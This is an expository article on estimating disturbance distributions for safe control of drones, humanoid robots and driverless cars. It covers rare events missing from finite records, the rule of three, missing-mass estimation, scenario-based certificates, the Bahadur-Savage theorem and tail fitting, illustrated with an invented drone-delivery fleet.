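# Learning disturbance distributions from data, and worst cases that never appear in the data

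## Disturbances, learned distributions and expected reward

A disturbance is any influence on a system that its controller does not choose, such as a gust of wind for a drone, a loose paving stone for a walking robot, or a flooded road for a driverless car. Many controllers rely on an estimate of how often each disturbance occurs. Engineers make this estimate from a finite record of observed disturbances, then search for the behaviour that earns the highest average score if the estimate is right. This works well for common disturbances, but the record contains few or no examples of the rarest ones, some of which can destroy the machine.

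### The system, the policy and the score

The standard description of a controlled system fits on one line. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that brings control theory and machine learning under one notation, write it in symbols. In words it is:

next state = f(state, action, d)

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as a drone's position, velocity and usually its tilt. The action is whatever the controller commands at that instant, such as more thrust from the rotors, and d is the disturbance. The function f, called the dynamics, gives the state a fraction of a second later based on the current state, action and disturbance. Then the controller picks a new action, a new disturbance arrives and the equation applies again.

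Sensors rarely measure d directly, so engineers infer it as the difference between where their model predicted the drone would go and where it went. Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) extract disturbances from flight data this way in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*. d therefore includes everything the model leaves out, such as wind, errors from a crude formula for the cushion of air under a drone close to the ground, and the tug of a parcel swinging on its rope.

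A policy is the rule by which a controller picks its action from what it observes. A reward is a numerical score for how things went: so many points for a delivered parcel, fewer for a late one, a large deduction for a crash. (Control theorists usually minimise a cost where machine-learning researchers maximise a reward. Apart from some bookkeeping, one is the other with the sign flipped.) Disturbances differ from run to run, and so does the reward. A designer who wants a single figure for a policy takes the average, weighting each disturbance by its probability:

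expected reward of a policy = sum over all d of P(d) × (reward of the policy when d occurs)

Here P is the disturbance distribution, which describes how likely the possible disturbances are. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its policy by trial and error, normally aims to maximize the average reward under P.

The same policy also has a probability of failure, which is the sum of P(d) over the disturbances that leave the system in a state the designer has ruled out, such as contact with the ground. This probability has to be defined over a time span. Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, note that a system exposed to disturbances of unlimited size will almost surely leave any bounded region if it runs forever. They therefore use the probability that it leaves a safe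 region within a fixed number of steps. Some designers require this probability to be zero, others require it to stay below a stated level, and many only subtract reward for unsafe behaviour and hope that maximising the expected reward will keep the system safe.

### Probabilities or a bound

Stochastic control treats d as random. *Distributionally Robust Regret Optimal Control Under Moment-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines it as finding the policy with the lowest expected cost under a known distribution of disturbances. Performance can drop sharply when the real distribution differs from the assumed one.

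In robust control, the designer fixes a disturbance bound, a set that should contain every disturbance that will ever occur, and looks for a policy that can handle all of them. Robust control does not use probabilities, so a rare gust at the edge of the bound counts as much as a breeze.

The bound should be as tight as possible while still capturing the unknown part of the dynamics, according to *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). In simulations in *Data-Driven Robust MPC for Unknown Nonlinear Systems via Set-Membership Learning* (2026), some disturbances fell outside a bound that was too small, and the construction behind the controller no longer held. The controller became overly cautious and performed worse when the bound was too large.

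In practice, designers who care about safety tend to overestimate the disturbances. Brunke and colleagues write that worst-case design "usually yields poor performance". Lavaei (2025), in *Data-Driven Stochastic Control*, quantifies this drawback. Suppose that the disturbance d is a single number between −0.2 and 0.2. A robust analysis has to allow for the square of the worst value, which is 0.04. If d is uniformly distributed over that range, the average square is only about 0.0133, a third as much, and the conditions that a safe controller must meet become easier to satisfy. In a simulated spacecraft with disturbances between −0.15 and 0.15 on each axis, the robust method found no controller. When Lavaei gave the same disturbances a uniform distribution, his method found one, with a guarantee of at least 93% safety over 20 time steps, at 96% confidence.

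Both analyses use the same interval, so the whole gain comes from an added assumption about how the disturbances are distributed within it. Lavaei grants that a robust controller may be the better choice where one can be found, because it adds no risk. He also points out that real disturbances may violate the bound, in which case the robust guarantee no longer holds either.

Hadjiloizou and colleagues tested how much a safety check restricts a learned controller by flying a palm-sized drone through a narrowing canyon built in their laboratory. Before each action took effect, the check computed every state the drone could reach under any disturbance within a bound. If the check failed, a conventional controller took over. In the canyon, only 24.99% of the learned controller's actions passed with a fixed worst-case bound, compared with 63.1% when the system kept re-estimating the bounds in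 flight. A narrower bound almost automatically lets more actions through, so these percentages measure the controller's freedom to act. Five flights per setting provide little evidence of how the narrower bounds would perform in unusual air. The result still shows why learning from data is appealing, because a controller that is overruled three times out of four is not very useful and gets little chance to learn.

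### How a distribution is learned

A designer can specify the disturbance distribution from expert knowledge or estimate it from data, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) allows for both. We write P for the true distribution and P-hat for the estimate. Four methods of computing P-hat from recorded data are common.

The simplest method is to count how often each disturbance occurs in the data. If gusts of a certain strength occurred on 3% of recorded flights, P-hat assigns them a probability of 3%, and it assigns zero to a gust that never occurred. Statisticians call the result the empirical distribution. *Policy Learning for Perturbance-wise Linear Quadratic Control Problem* (2025) describes it as the natural first step but warns that a policy designed as though P-hat were the true distribution can be highly sensitive to which cases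 happened to be in the sample.

Another way is to choose a standard curve and fit its few parameters to the data. The usual choice is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which has only two parameters, a mean and a standard deviation (a measure of spread). Unlike a count, a fitted curve gives some probability to values beyond the largest one recorded. How much it gives them depends on the choice of curve, and the data provide little check on that choice because most of them sit near the middle. The canyon drone's system took this approach, predicting a mean and a standard deviation for the next moments from its recent states, actions and disturbances. It set its bound at three standard deviations either side of the mean, a range that contains about 99.7% of disturbances if they really are Gaussian. Hadjiloizou and colleagues say that the disturbance has to be "well-behaved" and that the method does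 not natively support a person abruptly pushing the drone in mid-flight.

A Gaussian process also estimates how disturbances vary from place to place. It is a probability distribution over functions that assumes nearby points have similar values. Its uncertainty is small near the data and grows away from them. In *Learning Disturbances Online for Risk-Aware Control*, Akella, Wei and colleagues (2023) fitted one to less than a minute of drone flight in a wind tunnel. They divided the measured disturbances into blocks of 60, kept the largest from each block, added a margin, and fitted a surface intended to lie above at least 95% of the disturbances at every position. A controller that used the surface completed its course at least twice as fast as before. The method assumes that the 95% level changes by no more than a set amount between positions up to 3 metres apart (1 metre in one of the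 experiments). This assumption held on the data they had collected, but they could not check it beyond those data. By design, up to one disturbance in twenty can still exceed the surface.

The most flexible tool is a generative model, a neural network that produces new samples resembling its training data, as image generators do. In control, the network takes the current state as input and produces plausible disturbances for that state. The designer does not have to choose the shape of the distribution in advance, and the shape can differ from state to state.

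### A drone and a humanoid

Cosner and colleagues built such a model for a drone that flies aggressively close to the ground, training it on about two minutes of flight with a human pilot. A function h is positive while the drone is in its safe region and negative outside it. At every step, the controller changes the requested command as little as it can while keeping the expected value of h at the next step at or above a fixed fraction of its present value (99.75% in the drop tests). The safety margin can therefore shrink only slowly on average.

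In the hardest test, the drone carried a 0.55 kg load on a rope, which the model of the drone did not include. A simpler network that predicted a single best guess for d, with no spread, let the system leave the safe region, while the generative version had no violations. The published averages cover 14 trajectories, enough to show that modelling the spread helps but far too few to draw conclusions about events that happen once in thousands of flights.

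The method assumes that the errors may depend on the drone's state but not on the controller's action. The network learns a whole distribution, but the controller uses only its mean and its covariance (the spread in each direction, and how the directions vary together). Two distributions with the same mean and covariance therefore lead to the same action, even if one produces occasional extreme errors and the other never does. Risk remains even when the model is exact. In simulated descents, a controller that had the true mean and covariance left the safe region in 32% of 100 runs. The theoretical limit was 82%, which shows how loose such a guarantee can be.

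*SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.32 metres tall. SHIELD is a safety layer added to an existing walking controller, which it treats as a black box. In its simplified model, the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and d is the difference between that motion and the robot's actual motion. The training data were about six minutes of obstacle-free walking for each of two walking controllers. The network predicts from the last four states and commands, so it can capture delays that the latest state and command alone would not show. In tests, the robot walked past obstacles that it hit, or passed only after a long delay, when using a standard safety filter. It also walked outdoors among pedestrians.

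SHIELD includes a formula that bounds the probability of leaving the safe region within a given number of steps. It requires a ceiling on the variance of the safety margin, which Yang and colleagues set to the largest value in their experimental data. It also requires a ceiling on how far the margin can drop below its expected value in a single step. They derive this from the robot's maximum stride, reasoning that even a fall can move the body only a limited distance. The stride argument would still hold in conditions missing from the data because it depends on the robot's build, but the variance ceiling depends on the data alone. If a patch of ice makes the robot's motion more erratic than anything in the few minutes of recorded walking, the formula no longer applies, and it includes no check that would reveal this.

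### A fleet of delivery drones

An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish the quantities. A fictitious company delivers parcels by drone.

The company has recorded the strongest gust that the drone met on each of 10,000 flights, and the largest was 17 m/s. Every drone can take a fast route or a cautious route. A "severe gust", meaning one above 20 m/s, crashes a drone on the fast route but not on the cautious route. Under P, the true distribution, severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 50,000. The company doesn't know this figure, because it has only the record and any P-hat it makes from it.

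Here d is the strongest gust of a flight, and the policy is the choice of route. The probability of failure is 0.00002 per flight on the fast route and zero on the cautious one. If the company estimates these probabilities by counting failures in its record, it gets zero for both, and the fast route looks better because it delivers sooner. With one million flights a year, the fast route would lead to about 20 crashes a year from a cause that does not appear in the record.

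### Rarity, heavy tails and distribution shift

People often run together three separate reasons why a record can mislead.

A disturbance is rare if it has a low probability, whether or not it appears in the data. A severe gust that occurs on 1 flight in 50,000 is just as rare if the record happens to contain one. Rare disturbances need not lie at the extreme end of a scale, as a severe gust does. They can also be unusual kinds of events, such as a collision with a bird.

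A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of larger and larger values falls off slowly. For example, a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a heavier tail than a Gaussian, even when it is scaled to have the same mean and standard deviation. The chance of a value more than six standard deviations above the mean is about one in a billion for the Gaussian and about one in a thousand for the Student's t. A controller that uses only mean and covariance would treat the two alike. For the fleet, knowing that gusts above 20 m/s are rare is not enough to tell whether a gust of 30 m/s is practically impossible or only a few times rarer, because that depends on the tail. Yang and colleagues used a Student's t distribution in their simulations, but they clipped its tails, which removes the most extreme values.

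Distribution shift is a change in P between the time of the record and the time of use. Suppose the company opens a branch on a windy coast, where severe gusts come on 1 flight in 500. The old record is wrong about these gusts, even though they are no longer especially rare and even if the tail is thin. *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) observes that learned controllers usually assume that the training data and the conditions of use come from the same distribution. This leaves them notoriously vulnerable when the assumption is false. More data from the old routes would eventually include a rare gust, but it would not correct the record for the coast.

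## What a finite record can show about disturbances it does not contain

Even if the delivery company keeps to its old routes, so that the true distribution P does not change, and the strongest gust on each flight is independent of those on the others, a record of 10,000 flights will usually contain no severe gust.

### The chance of absence

A disturbance with probability p fails to occur on a given flight with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so over n flights:

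chance that the record does not contain the disturbance = (1 − p)^n

For the severe gust, p is 1 in 50,000 and n is 10,000, so (1 − p)^n is about 0.82. If 100 companies flew identical fleets and kept equally long records, about 82 of them would have no severe gust in their records, even though they had collected their data correctly. To have a 95% chance of recording at least one, a company needs about 150,000 flights, which brings (1 − p)^n down to 0.05.

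| Probability per flight | Chance of absence from 10,000 flights | Flights needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 82% | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 |

Rare disturbances also come in many kinds, so a company can record many rare events and still have no experience with most kinds. If each of 100 different hazards occurs on 1 flight in 50,000, together they affect about 1 flight in 500. A record of 10,000 flights should then contain about 20 such events, but on average it will lack 82 of the 100 kinds.

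### Why counting usually gives too low a figure

If a severe gust occurs on 1 in 50,000 flights, a record of 10,000 flights contains 0.2 severe gusts on average. Estimating the rate by counting is therefore unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many such records equals the true rate.

However, the number of gusts in any one record is a whole number, so it cannot be 0.2. In 82% of records the count is zero and so is the estimate. In about 16% the count is one, and the estimate of 1 in 10,000 is five times too high. In just under 2% the count is two or more, and the estimate is at least ten times too high. The average estimate equals the true rate because a few large overestimates balance many zeros, but a company with only one record cannot take that average.

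### The rule of three

A count of zero is still informative. If severe gusts occurred on 1 flight in 1,000, a clean record of 10,000 flights would be almost impossible, so the company can rule that frequency out. To find the highest value of p that remains plausible, set the chance of absence to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, crediting a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. Eypasch applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder, none of which had reported a blood-vessel injury that killed a patient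 or led to the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% for the largest series to 12% for the smallest. He thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

For the delivery company, the upper limit is 3 in 10,000 per flight, or 15 times the true value. The 95% confidence level is a property of the procedure. If a disturbance were more frequent than the limit, fewer than 5% of records this long would lack it. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) state the rule in a way that is harder to misread, saying that an event that did not occur among n patients could quite possibly occur three times among another n.

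The limit is a poor estimate of a disturbance's probability because it depends only on the length of the record. Every disturbance absent from 10,000 flights gets the same 3 in 10,000, whether it is a severe gust or a meteorite strike. A company that used this figure for 100 absent hazards would plan for one of them to occur on 3% of its flights, and might decide not to fly. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that upper limits chosen out of caution may backfire in later decisions. Drug regulators' guidance applies the rule of three to side effects first found after a drug goes on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the result can make a side effect look more common than it is.

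A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a distribution expressing what is known about p before the data arrive, and updates it with the record. Several standard priors are meant to represent knowing nothing about p, but they give different estimates. After 10,000 clean flights, a flat prior gives an average estimate of about 1 in 10,000, while the Jeffreys prior gives about 1 in 20,000. *The Role of Informative Priors* therefore recommends using outside information, which for the drones might be decades of wind measurements from a nearby airport. With no severe gusts in the record, the estimate then depends heavily on how good that information is.

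The rule of three also does not use the strength of the recorded gusts. A record whose largest gust was 19.9 m/s gives the same limit as one whose largest was 17 m/s. Using the strengths requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, used the formula to ask how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. They write R for the probability of completing a mile without a failure and C for the level of confidence:

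C = 1 − R^n, so n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take one hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of 2015. By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a death rate more than 200 times the human one.

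Even 275 million miles is enough only if no one dies during the test. A fleet as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5% chance of passing. A fleet twice as safe would still fail more than three times out of four. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if deaths do occur. Measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% takes about 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles. If the improvement is only 5%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

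More common harms take fewer miles to measure. Again assuming a perfect test, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about minor collisions from road testing long before they learn much about deaths. But a low rate of minor collisions is evidence about deaths only if both have the same causes, and mileage alone cannot establish that.

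### Missing mass

The calculations so far require naming a disturbance first. Statisticians can also estimate the missing mass, the total probability of everything absent from the record, without a list of those things. In the example with 100 hazards, a record that lacks 82 of them has a missing mass of 82 in 50,000, or about 1 in 600.

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the idea to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Biologists now use it to decide how many more genomes to sequence. The usual method is the Good-Turing estimate, which *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines as the fraction of observations that appear exactly once in the sample.

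Suppose the company records the causes of 200 abandoned deliveries. Rain accounts for 90, crosswinds for 60, lost radio links for 30 and weak batteries for 15. The other five each have a cause that appears only once: a kite string, a swarm of bees, a crane cable, a laser pointer and a falling branch. The Good-Turing estimate is therefore 5/200, or roughly a 2.5% chance that the next abandoned delivery will have a cause that is not on the list.

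This works because we can remove each observation from the record in turn and check whether it would have been new to the remaining 199. Only the kite string and the other four single cases would have been. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) derives the estimate by averaging this result over every observation. It also extends the method to measurements on a scale. Gusts measured to enough decimal places would all be different, so the plain method would put the missing mass at 100%. The extended version counts a gust as new only if no other recorded gust lies within a chosen distance of it, such as half a metre per second.

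Good-Turing works best when the record contains many kinds of rare event, and it works badly when there is only one kind. If the company classifies each flight only as "severe gust" or "no severe gust", most records of 10,000 flights contain no severe gust. Neither category then appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero, although the true missing mass is 1 in 50,000. If the record contains one severe gust, the estimate rises to 1 in 10,000, although the true missing mass is now zero. As with counting, the errors nearly cancel on average, but the estimate is wrong for almost every record.

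Having more categories does not solve the precision problem. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the mean squared error of Good-Turing at about 0.61/n for the least favourable distribution. With 10,000 observations, the typical error is about 0.8 percentage points, almost 400 times the probability of a severe gust. No estimator can reduce this worst-case error below half a percentage point. An error of that size may be acceptable to a biologist who wants to know whether 5% or 10% of genetic variation remains undiscovered, but it is too large to distinguish a hazard of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 5,000. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that, without restrictions on the distribution, no estimator of the missing mass can guarantee a small relative error, however much data it has.

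Even an exact value for the missing mass is not enough to calculate how much the unseen cases contribute to the expected loss. That contribution is the missing mass multiplied by the average loss when an unseen case occurs, and the record has no observations from which to estimate that average. The Good-Turing estimate is 2.5% whether the next new cause of an abandoned delivery is a dog asleep on the landing pad or a cable that brings the drone down on a playground.

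### Certificates from sampled disturbances

Engineers often want a guarantee for a whole design instead of an estimate for one hazard. The scenario approach, which Calafiore and Campi introduced in 2006, provides such a guarantee without assuming anything about the shape of P. The designer collects n independent disturbances, called scenarios, and finds the best design that works for all of them. A theorem then gives an upper bound on the probability that the next disturbance will make the design fail.

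In the simplest case, the company has to choose one number, the gust speed that its drones must withstand. Strength costs money, so the best design that survives every recorded gust is one built for exactly 17 m/s. For a design with a single adjustable number, the general condition in *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) reduces to:

(1 − ε)^n ≤ β

Here ε (epsilon) is the largest acceptable probability that a new disturbance makes the design fail, and β (beta) is the chance of drawing a misleading set of scenarios. This is the same formula as the one for absence. With 10,000 flights and β at 0.05, ε is 3 in 10,000, so the company can certify with 95% confidence that a flight will stay within the design limit with probability at least 0.9997.

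Real designs have more adjustable numbers, and with more freedom a design can fit the recorded scenarios closely and still fail on others. If m is the number of adjustable quantities and the problem is convex (roughly, a blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable), a sufficient number of scenarios is:

n ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + m)

*PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) and *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) both use this formula. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately" refers to ε, the fraction of disturbances for which the design may fail, and "probably" refers to β. If many companies each collected a record and built a design this way, at most a fraction β of the designs would have a true failure probability above ε.

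People can easily mistake "99.9% confidence" on a certificate for a 99.9% chance of safety. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra scenarios, because β enters the formula only through a logarithm. With 15 adjustable quantities and ε at 0.01, 95% confidence takes about 3,600 scenarios and 99.9999% takes about 5,800. Lowering ε takes many more. At 99.9% confidence, the same design would need about 2.2 million scenarios to bring ε down to 1 in 50,000, the frequency of the severe gust.

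*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to systems that move step by step. Wu and colleagues look for a barrier function h like the one in Cosner and colleagues' drone controller. It is positive only inside the safe region, and there is a limit on how fast it can shrink. In their experiments, h must keep at least 99% of its present value at the next step. A system that starts where h is positive therefore stays safe. Cosner and colleagues imposed the limit on the average over disturbances, while a robust method imposes it for every possible disturbance. Wu and colleagues impose it for every sampled disturbance and use the scenario theorem to cover the disturbances they did not sample.

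The resulting guarantee covers every state where h is positive. With confidence 1 − β, where β is the paper's δ, the system stays in that set for one step with probability at least 1 − ε, and for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^k.

In their first example, a simulated system with two state variables, the robust method certified about 45% of the safe region, and the sampled version certified about 65% with ε at 0.01. In a simulated predator-prey system, the robust method could not certify any state, while the sampled version certified about 73% of the region with ε at 0.1. In a jet-engine model, the sampled version certified nothing either, even with ε at 0.99. Wu and colleagues then switched to a barrier condition that has to hold only on average over the samples. The probability of safety they could certify this way was only about 0.01 lower than with the true distribution, but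 it covers a single step.

One reason given for averaging is that the stricter method gives a rare extreme in the sample as much weight as a common disturbance, which can make the certificate needlessly restrictive. Neither method gives any weight to an extreme that is absent from the sample. Both methods assume that the engineers know the dynamics f exactly and that every disturbance lies within some bounded set.

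### How a small risk accumulates

The company's certificate allows up to 3 failures in 10,000 flights, or up to 300 crashes in a year if the fleet makes a million flights. The true figure on the fast route is about 20, but no one could tell from the certificate whether it was 20 or 300.

The chance of at least one crash in k flights is 1 − (1 − ε)^k. If ε is at the certified limit, this chance is 26% after 1,000 flights, 50% after about 2,300 and 95% after 10,000. To certify no more than one crash in a million flights, the company would need three million flights without a crash, which would take three years at its present rate.

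Guarantees per control step weaken much faster. In Wu and colleagues' first example, with an ε of 0.01, the system stays safe for five steps with a probability of at least 0.95. That guarantee falls to about 0.61 over 50 steps and below 0.01 over 500. These are lower limits, so the system may do far better, but the certificate is not evidence that it will.

Suppose the drone's controller acts 50 times a second on a ten-minute flight, or 30,000 times in all. To keep the failure probability for the whole flight to at most 3 in 10,000, the company must limit it to about 1 in 100 million per step. By the rule of three, the company then needs 300 million sampled steps. Ten thousand flights provide exactly that many, so the company seems to have enough data.

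### When observations are not independent

The time steps in a flight record are not independent. A gust lasts for seconds, so measurements a fiftieth of a second apart are nearly identical. The two minutes of flight data that Cosner and colleagues used to train their model can contain thousands of such measurements and still come from a single spell of weather.

One remedy is to treat a whole stretch of time as one observation. In predictive control, the controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) describes how each scenario can be an entire sequence of disturbances over the planning period. The disturbances within a sequence may then depend on each other in any way, provided that the sequences are independent. For the drones, counting each flight as one observation reduces the data from 300 million steps to 10,000 flights.

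Flights can depend on each other too. Suppose the company collected its record over 100 days with 100 flights a day, and severe gusts occur only on storm days. One day in 5,000 is a storm day, and on those days 1 flight in 10 meets a severe gust. The overall frequency is still 1 flight in 50,000. But the record now contains no severe gusts unless it includes a storm day, so the chance that it contains none rises from 82% to 98%. For a 95% chance of recording one, the company would need about 15,000 days, or 1.5 million flights, ten times as many as before.

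The effective size of this record is closer to 100 than to 10,000. The company can claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of days are storm days, but not that severe gusts affect at most 3 flights in 10,000, even though the true rate is lower. The average number of crashes on the fast route also stays the same, but the crashes happen together, about ten on one bad day after years with none.

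Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats miles as independent trials, and the dependence between them is mostly mild. The blog Driverless Future objected in 2016 that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. The blog's figures give about 1.09 deaths per fatal crash, so the correction would increase the 275 million miles by only about 9%. Shared software is a more serious source of dependence, because a single fault can affect the whole fleet.

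### When the distribution changes

Distribution shift also undermines all these guarantees, because the scenario theorem defines ε under the distribution that produced the scenarios. On the windy coast, where severe gusts occur on 1 flight in 500, the fast route would lose about 2,000 drones in a million flights. The certificate allows only 300 because it was calculated for the old routes, where it still holds.

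A comparison can go wrong for the same reason. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) warns against comparing the record of vehicles in low-risk conditions with averages that include high-risk ones. The human benchmark also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so if a fleet took decades to match one year's figure, that figure might be out of date by then. Similarly, when the software changes, miles driven by the old version are evidence for the new one only to the extent that the two behave alike.

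With more data, the company would detect the change on the coast fairly quickly, since it would have a 95% chance of meeting a severe gust within its first 1,500 flights there. On the fast route, though, the first severe gust would cause a crash.

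## Estimating disturbances larger than any on record

The strongest gust in the delivery company's record is 17 m/s, but a drone on the fast route crashes in gusts above 20 m/s. To estimate how often such gusts will occur, the company has to extrapolate from its data.

If the flights are independent, the chance that the next flight sets a new maximum is at most 1 in 10,001, whatever the shape of P, because the strongest of 10,001 gusts is no more likely to come last than in any other position. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) include a two-sided version of this result as an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. The result limits how often a new maximum occurs but not how large it is, so the next gust could be 17.1 m/s or 40 m/s. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) point out in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, regions without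 data contain no information, so any statistical guarantee there requires additional assumptions.

### The Bahadur-Savage theorem

The problem is worst for averages, because one enormous loss can outweigh the losses from thousands of ordinary flights. Suppose the company wants an upper confidence limit on its average loss per flight that is correct at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution of losses. Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful limit exists, because any method that meets this requirement must return an infinite limit on at least 95% of records.

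The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, the average loss is $2 per flight. The second is the same except that on 1 flight in 10 million a disturbance does $1 billion of damage, which raises the average to about $102. A record of 10,000 flights from the second world has a 99.9% chance of containing no such disturbance, in which case it looks like a record from the first.

In the second world, the method must give a limit of at least $102 on 95% of records. Because the two worlds produce the same records 99.9% of the time, it must also give a limit of at least $102 on 94.9% of records in the first world, where the true average is $2. If the damage is $1 trillion instead, the limit has to reach about $100,000. We can make the damage as large as we like, so no finite limit is high enough.

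A longer record does not help, because the same argument applies to ten million flights if the disturbance is a thousand times rarer and the damage a thousand times greater. According to *Pointwise vs. Uniform Consistency in Level*, a set of lecture notes, the theorem requires only three conditions: every distribution under consideration has a finite mean, every value of the mean is possible, and any mixture of two of these distributions is also under consideration.

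The company needs an actual number, such as a ceiling on the average squared loss, and not just the knowledge that the tail is thin in some general sense. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, point out that the result holds even if the average of every power of the loss (its square, its cube and so on) is finite. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) describes estimating a mean without any such numerical ceiling as provably impossible.

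Standard software still gives a finite interval. One popular method, the bootstrap, draws many new samples from the record and measures how much their averages vary. If the record contains no severe gust, the new samples don't either, so the 95% interval for the crash rate on the fast route runs from zero to zero. This happens on 82% of records of 10,000 flights, so the "95%" interval contains the true rate at most 18% of the time. Romano and Wolf use the same construction to show that a bootstrap interval's probability of containing the true value can be as low as zero.

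The theorem also matters for controllers that use a disturbance bound. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, lists the variance and the largest possible value among quantities that a sample cannot bound from above without further restrictions. An engineer who sets the bound at the largest recorded disturbance plus a margin is therefore assuming something about the tail.

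### What a ceiling on losses changes

If no flight can lose more than a known amount B, the second world of the proof is impossible once the damage exceeds B, and finite limits become available. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simple interval. For losses between zero and B, it is:

average recorded loss ± B × √(ln(2/α) / 2n)

Here α is the permitted chance of error. With 10,000 flights and α at 0.05, the margin is about 1.4% of B. If the worst possible loss is a $10,000 drone, the margin is $136 per flight, which is more than a delivery is likely to earn.

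This simple interval is often wider than necessary. If the record contains no losses, the rule of three limits the probability of a loss to 3 in 10,000, and so the average loss to $3 per flight. Romano and Wolf constructed an interval that is always valid for bounded losses and, in large samples, is about as narrow as the usual Gaussian interval.

All these limits are proportional to B, which has to come from outside the record. If a falling drone could cause $10 million of harm on the ground, the limit rises from $3 to $3,000 for the same 10,000 flights. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) lists other restrictions that can replace a ceiling, such as a known variance or a condition on the tail.

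### Fitting the tail

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, makes an assumption about how the tail thins out. Its main method for individual large values, called peaks over threshold, starts with a high threshold. The company chooses 12 m/s, which gusts exceeded on 100 of its 10,000 flights. It sets the other 9,900 flights aside and keeps the excesses, meaning the amounts by which those 100 gusts exceeded 12 m/s. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them, in which:

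chance that an excess is greater than x = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ (sigma) sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ (xi) determines how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ). Analysts usually choose the values of σ and ξ that make the observed excesses most probable. To extrapolate, the company puts in x = 8, the distance from 12 to 20 m/s, and multiplies by the 1% of flights that exceed the threshold:

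P-hat(gust above 20 m/s) = 0.01 × (1 + 8ξ/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape affects how quickly gust speed rises as gusts become rarer, for example from the speed that 1 flight in 100 exceeds to the speeds that 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 exceed. With a shape of zero and a scale of 1 m/s, each tenfold drop in frequency adds 2.3 m/s. With a shape of +0.1, each increase is about 1.26 times the previous one, and the speeds have no upper limit. With a shape of −0.1, each increase is only 0.79 times the previous one, and the speeds never exceed 22 m/s.

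The justification is a theorem proved in the 1970s by Balkema and de Haan and by Pickands. As the threshold rises towards the upper end of the distribution, the distribution of the suitably rescaled excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution. Engelke and colleagues compare this theorem to the central limit theorem, by which averages of many kinds of data approach a Gaussian.

The theorem requires the ratio between successive steps in the tail to settle to a constant. Pickands (1975) states in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics* that his condition holds for all common continuous distributions. *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold* (2025) notes that assuming this type of condition is much weaker than assuming the whole distribution is known.

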